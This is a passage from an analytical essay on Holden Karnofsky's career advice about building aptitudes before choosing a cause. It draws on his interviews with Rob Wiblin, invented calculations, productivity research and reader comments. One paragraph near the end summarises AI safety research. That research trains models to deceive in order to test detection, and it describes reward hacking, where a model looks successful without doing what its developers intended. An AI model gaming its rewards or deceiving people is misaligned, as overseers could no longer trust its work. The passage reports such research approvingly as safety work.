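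His other rule is to take intuitions and feelings seriously. Many people know instinctively what they want to try next, and he thinks estimates of impact usually shouldn't override this, because people learn faster when they are curious and excited. He doesn't claim that the instinct identifies the right long-term career, since most good careers involve finding out that some job isn't what one pictured. Both rules rest on his belief that how good a person is at an aptitude usually matters more than which aptitude it is.

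An invented person, Bridget, illustrates how the steps fit together, though not whether they work. She is 23, has a history degree and wants to research AI policy, but four think tanks have turned her down. At university she liked writing essays and managing the student theatre company, where she handled the budget, rehearsals and quarrels. Research excites her more, so she guesses that her aptitude is research.

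*Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*, a 45- to 60-minute worksheet based on the post, could help her at this stage. Users list what they are excellent at, or could become excellent at, and then think of low-effort tests for the next few weeks. But the worksheet starts with the problems longtermists need to solve and the skills that would take, whereas Karnofsky starts with the person.

The next step is to take a job that uses the aptitude. Karnofsky thinks people can almost always find one, because they can look in any cause. A beginner can try research without a job by picking a question, reasoning their way to a view, writing it up so that others can follow each step, and discussing it online. Easier ways to start include criticising a well-known argument, checking one of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates, or making forecasts and explaining them. The work needn't be original,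 since people tend to discover where they are confused when they write out even a standard view in detail. Bridget takes a job in a bookshop four days a week and spends her Fridays studying how governments regulated earlier dangerous technologies.

Then she has to judge the evidence, which in most jobs means promotions, her closest colleagues' enthusiasm, and whether she enjoys the work and could keep it up for years. People who share none of her views about the future can judge most of this. Karnofsky says that in government, for example, peers can tell a newcomer after about a year whether they are moving up or stalling. He stresses that these signs are evidence about the aptitude, not about the cause. Somebody who fails as a researcher at an AI lab has learned something about their aptitude for research, but hardly anything about whether AI was the right problem to work on.

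Wiblin asked why aptitudes should be easier to test than career paths, and Karnofsky said he wasn't really sure. He had noticed that doing well in the first year of a 20-year plan is weak evidence of how year 15 will go, whereas a project manager who keeps getting promoted will probably keep improving. That seems right for management, where feedback is frequent, but is less obvious for research, where a beginner may wait a long time for anyone to respond.

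After two years, Bridget has published three short pieces and spent many Fridays cleaning her flat. A few strangers have left polite comments, but nobody in the field has contacted her. She has missed every milestone, including simply producing work, which Karnofsky expects to be the hardest for many people. Her trial can't rule out that she would have done better with a supervisor, but he thinks this sort of research currently takes a lot of self-direction anywhere, so she has good reason to switch.

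Her second guess comes from the theatre company. She becomes office manager at a twelve-person firm that sells scheduling software to clinics. Karnofsky is especially keen on small, growing organisations because newcomers get to try many things. Within 18 months she has been promoted twice, she is hiring staff and running projects, and her boss tells everyone how good she is.

The firm has nothing to do with AI, which bothers Bridget. Karnofsky answers that early in this kind of career, performing well matters more than the mission, as long as the work is reasonably enjoyable. If the lack of impact made it hard for her to get out of bed, he would tell her to find a job that excited her more. He has that problem himself whenever he thinks another job could do more good. Bridget stays because she is happy enough at the firm.

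### When the question becomes "which problem?"

Karnofsky doesn't want people to build aptitudes forever. He asks them whether they are still learning and growing, and whether they want to do this kind of work long term. He says that once someone is very good at the work, happy to continue and no longer growing fast, his advice starts to sound much more like 80,000 Hours' advice. He tells them to work on AI and tries to help them find a way to do it.

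The cause can also matter earlier. If one of two exciting job offers were in AI, Karnofsky would take that one, even if it were somewhat less exciting. He would turn down an AI job that was dull and taught little.

Wiblin pointed out that employers often hire people who know the field and the people in it, so changing cause may be harder than Karnofsky implies. Karnofsky agreed that this was true of some jobs. An adviser on AI policy must eventually know a lot about AI, though they could spend their first years on another subject. Managers may never need that expertise, and some of the best AI scientists he knew had been physicists or biologists who caught up "frighteningly quickly".

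At 31, Bridget runs operations for the firm, which now employs 90 people, but she hasn't learned much for a year. She starts looking for a similar job in AI safety. This has become easier since Karnofsky wrote the post. In January 2024, his *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* pointed to a good number of promising jobs for people who knew little about AI. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he went further and argued that the field needed legal, policy, security and operations skills as well as machine learning researchers. He had joined Anthropic that year, so he had an interest in getting people to apply.

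### What to do without direct work

Some people will never get direct work, because their aptitude doesn't lead there or because no suitable job appears. Karnofsky thinks they can still do a lot of good and lists several ways in the post.

People can get friends and colleagues interested in longtermism without pestering them, and can host or attend events and make them better for newcomers. Someone who is good at their job and pleasant to know makes the ideas look more respectable. Karnofsky likes it when people complain about what makes the community hard to join, because those who already fit in may not notice. He felt odd including raising children, but thinks it takes a lot of work and probably makes the long-run future better.

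He puts donating late in the list because he thinks people have overemphasised earning to give. In 2021 longtermists had no obvious equivalent of GiveWell's top charities. He suggested that they invest the money until a good opportunity came up, or enter a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a randomly chosen winner decides where it all goes. Either option would free them from researching donations every year.

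Above all, Karnofsky wants people to stay ready to switch jobs. In the interview he imagines a stranger telling someone who is comfortable in a successful career that their skills turn out to matter for the long-run future. To use those skills, the person would have to join a weird organisation, take a huge pay cut and perhaps move. Most people in that position would say no.

The value of being ready depends on the chance that such an offer comes, the chance that the person accepts it, and the good they would then do. To take invented numbers, suppose two equally skilled people each have a 20% chance of getting an offer. If readiness gives one a 90% chance of accepting it and the other has a 10% chance, their chances of ending up in the job are 18% and 2%, a ninefold difference.

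To be ready, a person needs enough savings to live on less, and needs to know enough longtermists not to feel completely lost among them. They also have to get used to the idea of giving up status and comfort, which Karnofsky thinks probably takes deliberate work. Good physical and mental health helps too.

80,000 Hours' *Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025) excerpts a later interview in which Karnofsky returned to the point. He warned that switching gets harder the further people are into their careers. He also said that a thriving accountant who is ready to work on AI has a higher expected impact than somebody who has forced themselves into alignment research and is barely keeping the job. But he acknowledged that nobody can measure readiness or brag about it at an EA meetup. People can also easily overestimate their own readiness, because they only find out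 whether they are ready when an offer arrives.

Bridget has saved a year's living costs and goes to a monthly meetup. When an AI safety nonprofit in another city offers her a job as head of operations at 40% less than she earns now, she accepts. Without the offer, she would still have had a career she was good at, and colleagues who took her seriously when she talked about AI.

### Karnofsky's warning about advice

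Karnofsky doesn't think anyone should follow this procedure just because he recommends it. He told Wiblin that it is hard to have justified empirical beliefs about career choice, and that his own views come mostly from looking at people who do great work and asking how they got there. Someone he advises may already have 99% of the relevant information, including how a job would feel every day.

At the end of the post, Karnofsky writes that he is nervous about giving career advice even to people he knows well, and more nervous about publishing it for strangers. He discourages readers from "taking advice", by which he means making a radically different decision because of what they imagine a particular person would want. He hopes they will weigh his points on their merits and use their own judgement.

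## Is it better to become excellent at something or to start on the right problem?

Karnofsky thought in 2021 that AI might determine the very long-run future, yet he told people early in their careers not to worry much about whether their jobs had anything to do with AI. Wiblin found this a strange combination. Karnofsky's argument for it has four premises:

- People predict their careers badly, so a 20-year plan to reach a particular job will probably fail.
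- People can find out fairly early whether they are good at a kind of work.
- A person's impact depends more on how good they are at an aptitude than on which aptitude it is.
- Excellent people get to know other excellent people, which creates opportunities that nobody could have planned.

The argument depends mostly on the premise about impact. Karnofsky wrote in his post that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them", but he was comparing only the nine aptitudes on his list, which he had picked because they all looked useful. In the interview he extended the idea to causes, more cautiously. He asked whether anyone can know enough about causes for the predictable differences between them to outweigh the differences in how good a person will be at the work. He answered "usually not", then softened this to saying that the two are at least competitive.

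He gave his own career as an example. If he had gone into AI at 23, he said, he would have worked outside deep learning, on methods that turned out not to be very useful. Instead he learned to build an organisation that answers hard research questions, which later helped him investigate the most important century. On connections, he pointed out that AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many of those people made their names in other fields.

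### The trouble with learning from successful people

Karnofsky admitted that he bases his view mostly on people who have done great things. When Wiblin asked for specific stories, Karnofsky said it felt like everyone he knew was an example, and mentioned himself, his wife and Open Philanthropy's staff.

This sample leaves out people who became good at something but never found a way to use it on an important problem. Suppose 100 people build an aptitude elsewhere and 5 of them later do excellent work on AI, while 10 people start in AI and 3 of them do excellent work. Someone who meets only the eight successes will notice that most of them built an aptitude elsewhere first, even though the people who started in AI were six times as likely to succeed.

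Wiblin suspected his own sample was skewed the other way. He knew many people, himself included, who had chosen a job for its impact very early and done well, though all of them had also expected to flourish in it. Karnofsky replied that the distinction often "dissolves". Someone who joins Open Philanthropy for the impact and turns out to be very good at the work fits either theory, so such examples don't show which is right.

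### A break-even calculation

Whether the argument works depends on how much better a person would be at the less important job, and on the chance that they later move to the important problem. Karnofsky gave no numbers for either, so the numbers here are invented.

If impact is importance times skill, a person who works at skill 1 on a problem of importance 10 (job A) has an impact of 10. In job B, the person works at skill 5 on a problem of importance 1, with a chance p of later moving to the more important problem at the same skill. Job B's impact is 5 if they stay and 50 if they move, so its expected impact is 5 + 45p, which is higher than job A's if p is more than about 0.11. If their skill in job B were only 1.5, its expected impact would be 1.5 + 13.5p, and p would have to be more than about 0.63.

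| Skill at job B (skill at A is 1) | Chance of moving that B needs if A's problem is worth 10 | Chance B needs if A's problem is worth 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Making the important problem ten times more important hardly changes the result, because it also makes a later move to that problem more valuable. With skill s at job B, a 1/s chance of moving later is always enough to justify starting with B, however important the problem is. So Karnofsky can consistently believe that AI matters far more than anything else and still advise people to start elsewhere, as long as they would become much better there and have a fair chance of moving to AI later.

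The calculation favors Karnofsky's argument by assuming that the person in job A never improves. If they would reach skill 2 by doing the work, someone with skill 5 at job B needs a chance of one in three rather than one in nine.

### How much people differ, and how early it shows

Benjamin Todd's *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021) summarises his and Max Daniel's review of research on how much performance varies. In many regular jobs, the top 10% of workers produce about a quarter of the output, which makes them roughly three times as productive as everyone else on average. The top 1% produce 3 to 4% of the output, so they are three to four times as productive as the average worker. A fivefold difference is therefore too high for ordinary work, unless the person would be unusually bad at job A.

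Performance varies much more in some fields. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value of all the companies it has funded. The top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median bestselling author. Todd suggests that in scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a researcher's expected output several times.

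But such differences can guide a career only if people can predict them. As 80,000 Hours points out, a lottery has very unequal results even though every ticket has the same chance. The best evidence that differences are predictable comes from science, where scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later publications. Entrepreneurs differ enormously in their results, but a founder may need years to find out how good they are. Office managers get quicker feedback, but they probably differ much less. So Karnofsky's premises about early evidence and large differences may both be true without applying to the same aptitude.

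A newer review, *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025), seems at first to contradict the idea that early success shows who will excel. It examined data on more than 34,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions and leading chess players. The world's ten best chess players under 14 and the ten best adults were nearly 90% different people. Most of the top achievers had performed worse than many of their peers when young. They had also progressed more gradually and practised a wider range of disciplines than people just below their level.

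However, elite groups are so small that even a good predictor will miss most of their future members. In the same review, 18% of international-level junior athletes later reached that level as adults, which must be far above the rate for ordinary young athletes. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that among less exceptional people, better early performance generally predicts better later performance. Most people who want career advice belong to this less exceptional group. The finding about wide early practice fits Karnofsky's encouragement to experiment, though it comes mainly from children and teenagers rather than adults in their first jobs.

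There is much less evidence that skills transfer between causes. Karnofsky relies mostly on examples of people he knows, such as physicists and biologists who became excellent AI scientists.

### Objections from Wiblin and from readers

Wiblin worried about people who will never be exceptional at anything but could be good at something important. If they focus on whatever they do best, they may end up with neither an important job nor the rewards of excellence. Karnofsky worried about this "a little bit" but thought his argument still applied at lower levels of skill, because being good is better than being okay, and people who are good at what they do also know others who are.

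That doesn't really answer Wiblin, whose imagined person gives up a lot of importance for a little extra skill. That trade is in the bottom row of the table, where job B needs a chance of well over half. Karnofsky's stronger reply was that he was talking about his own list of aptitudes. He would usually rather have a good person at one of those than an okay person at another, and someone who stays within the list gives up much less importance. He would tell a future NBA Most Valuable Player to choose basketball over barely finishing a doctorate in AI, but in almost all cases he would recommend AI research to someone who wants a lot of impact.

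Wiblin also worried that knowledge of a field doesn't transfer, and Karnofsky agreed that this was true for some jobs. In the calculation, if only half of the skill carries over, someone with skill 5 at job B needs a 25% chance of moving instead of 11%, which is still achievable for many people.

80,000 Hours had also seen people take this sort of advice too far. Wiblin said some readers who could already have got jobs as AI safety researchers went into consulting to build career capital, so 80,000 Hours started telling people to take the job they ultimately want if they can get it. Karnofsky generally agreed, except in the case of someone who could work on AI but loves statistics and is full of ideas for it, because statistics might make them a better AI researcher anyway.

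Several readers raised objections under the post. Linch, who had reported widespread regret over doctorates, said regret was even more common among longtermists with medical degrees, at over 80%. These figures are impressions drawn from one person's acquaintances. Daniel, who had praised the post's emphasis on conventional success, conceded that he had described his view badly. He now thought it mattered more whether people were constantly working at the edge of their abilities, and whether colleagues would struggle to name anyone better at a particular skill.

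Linch also argued that generalists who drop everything often win in a crisis. Early cryptocurrency traders made fortunes without decades of preparation, and amateurs produced some of the best COVID forecasts. Much of the important work in AI safety seemed to come from fairly junior people. Linch therefore suggested that people sometimes practise working in "crunch mode" rather than climb steadily in a competitive field.

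Karnofsky accepted that newcomers can rise quickly in a neglected field, and thought joining one could be an excellent move. But he expected a crisis over AI to offer the best opportunities to people who already held senior posts in AI labs or government, could run large projects, had big audiences or had spent years working with large models. He doubted people need much practice at dropping everything, as long as they don't become too attached to their current jobs. Linch's examples partly support him, since many of the successful crypto traders had already been excellent traders or programmers. But Karnofsky's remark that effort mattered more than foresight during COVID is closer to Linch's view.

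The harshest comment came from a reader who thought the post had probably been "net-negative" for their life plans. They had taken it to mean they could "sorta continue life as normal" while getting better at a few things. They thought it was better to work out which skills the future needs and then build those. They also warned readers to be suspicious of advice that endorses what they already planned to do. But they added that they might now be neglecting their own long-term skills.

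Karnofsky did not reply under the post, but he told Wiblin that he often just gives people permission to do what they wanted to do anyway. He thinks this is valuable because some people force themselves into a job they have calculated to be high-impact, burn out, and then do what they could have done from the start. The reader is right that permission can become an excuse. The post includes tests of progress and advice to give the mission more weight once people stop growing quickly, but somebody who enjoys their job can easily put that off.

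Another commenter said it was unwelcoming to address the post only to longtermists, when most of the aptitudes would be just as useful to anyone trying to do good. Karnofsky apologised and explained that he thought most about longtermism, that career choice was probably hardest there, and that a list for all of EA would have had noticeable gaps. The four premises don't require longtermism. But the case for building skills first is strongest in fields with few clear projects, such as longtermism in 2021, and weaker in fields like global health, where people already know many useful things to do.

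### If AI leaves little time

Karnofsky called a beginner's yearly impact a "rounding error" compared with what they can do once they are really good. That is only true if they have enough time left after becoming good. Linch imagined people spending 5 to 20 years becoming world-class, and Karnofsky thought founders sometimes need more than ten years before they can move on.

Another invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a person can either do 10 units of good a year on AI starting now or spend ten years building a skill. After building the skill, they have an even chance of doing 50 units a year on AI and otherwise do 5 a year elsewhere, for an average of 27.5. If only the years before transformative AI count, building the skill is better only if transformative AI is more than about 16 years away. The break-even point drops to about 8 years with five years of preparation,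 and to about 3 with two.

In late 2026, informed people still disagree by a decade or more about when AI will match the best human experts. A plan that takes ten years to produce results now looks unwise unless one is confident that AI progress will be slow, but spending two or three years learning is reasonable on most views.

This assumes that every year before transformative AI matters equally, which may be wrong. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025 and published that October, Karnofsky argued that a few months with roughly human-level AI could yield "millions of person-years" of work, some of it on making later systems safe. If so, who is skilled and trusted during those months might matter most. That would make preparation more valuable, but only for people who finish it in time.

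AI could also make the skill less valuable. Wiblin suggested in the interview that AI might speed up cancer research 10 or 100 times from about 2030, and that today's researchers might then feel they had partly wasted their time. People who spend years on a skill that AI then learns could feel the same. For example, Karnofsky's 2021 advice to would-be software engineers is riskier to follow now that AI writes so much software. If AI takes over beginners' tasks in other fields too, people will have fewer chances to get the early promotions that he treats as evidence of fit.

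### What Karnofsky said in 2025

In the 2025 interview, Karnofsky thought AI safety had changed completely. In 2016, he said, people either theorised or tried to persuade others, and could rarely tell whether it was working. When he wrote about the most important century, he called one post a "call to vigilance" because he had no actions to recommend. By 2025 he had a list of 39 useful projects he was excited about, many with clear goals.

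For example, researchers can train a model to deceive people and then test ways of detecting or correcting the deception. They can also work on "reward hacking", in which a model finds a way to look successful without doing what its developers intended. One remedy is to tell the model during training that such tricks are fine, then tell it the opposite when people use it. This is meant to keep training from teaching the model to ignore what people want. Karnofsky said this apparently helps somewhat, and a team can measure whether it does. His list also included security, protective equipment for pandemics and rules for how AI systems should treat users.

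Karnofsky's advice on choosing between such jobs was much the same as in 2021. Once several options look competitive, he thinks estimates of impact are too noisy to be much use, and people should go where they would thrive. But he was far more insistent that they look at AI. Although he couldn't guarantee anyone a job, he called it "insane" for interested listeners not to have tried to get one.

The growth in AI jobs raises the chance of moving from job B into AI. It also makes job A better, because people can now build an aptitude while working on the important problem itself, with a manager and regular feedback. For someone who can get such a job and would do well in it, the improvement to job A is probably the bigger change, so they should usually try AI first. Someone who would be miserable or mediocre in it still has good reason to start elsewhere.

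Karnofsky worked at Anthropic, where he helped craft its safety strategy according to Fortune (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), and he had a large financial stake in the company through his wife. This gives listeners reason to be especially wary of his argument that a company like Anthropic is the best place for many people to work. His claim that there are many more jobs is easier to trust because listeners can check it against job boards. He also suggested that people who search by number of openings might tilt towards nonprofits.

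Karnofsky thought AI was probably the most important problem, but not by "orders and orders of magnitude", partly because any one project is only slightly more likely to help than to harm. He recalled people telling him it was crazy to work on GiveWell if he understood AI, but he believed GiveWell's success ended up benefiting AI safety.

### What 80,000 Hours did with the framework

After the post appeared, an 80,000 Hours staff member commented that the organization's five broad career categories were too general, and that its "priority paths" often overshadowed them. The staff member could see 80,000 Hours adapting some of Karnofsky's material, which it later did in its guidance on skills.

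*Serendipity, weird bets, & cold emails that actually work* (2025), 80,000 Hours' April compilation of advice from 16 podcast guests, also opens with an extract from his 2021 interview, under the heading "Holden Karnofsky on just kicking ass at whatever". The extract leaves out both of Wiblin's objections and Karnofsky's warning that plenty of aptitudes are unlikely to lead anywhere good. Listeners therefore hear a bolder version of the advice than he gave, although in a later extract he says that a job on a key AI priority is ideal for anyone who can thrive in it.

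Two other guests in the compilation offer ways to avoid staying in a comfortable job by default. Sarah Eustis-Guthrie, who shut down her own charity, recommends setting dates in advance to question one's plan. Danny Hernandez, who has studied AI progress, suggests deciding beforehand what evidence would make one change direction. He gives the example of Allan Dafoe, who had decided to start working on AI policy once a computer beat the best humans at the board game Go.
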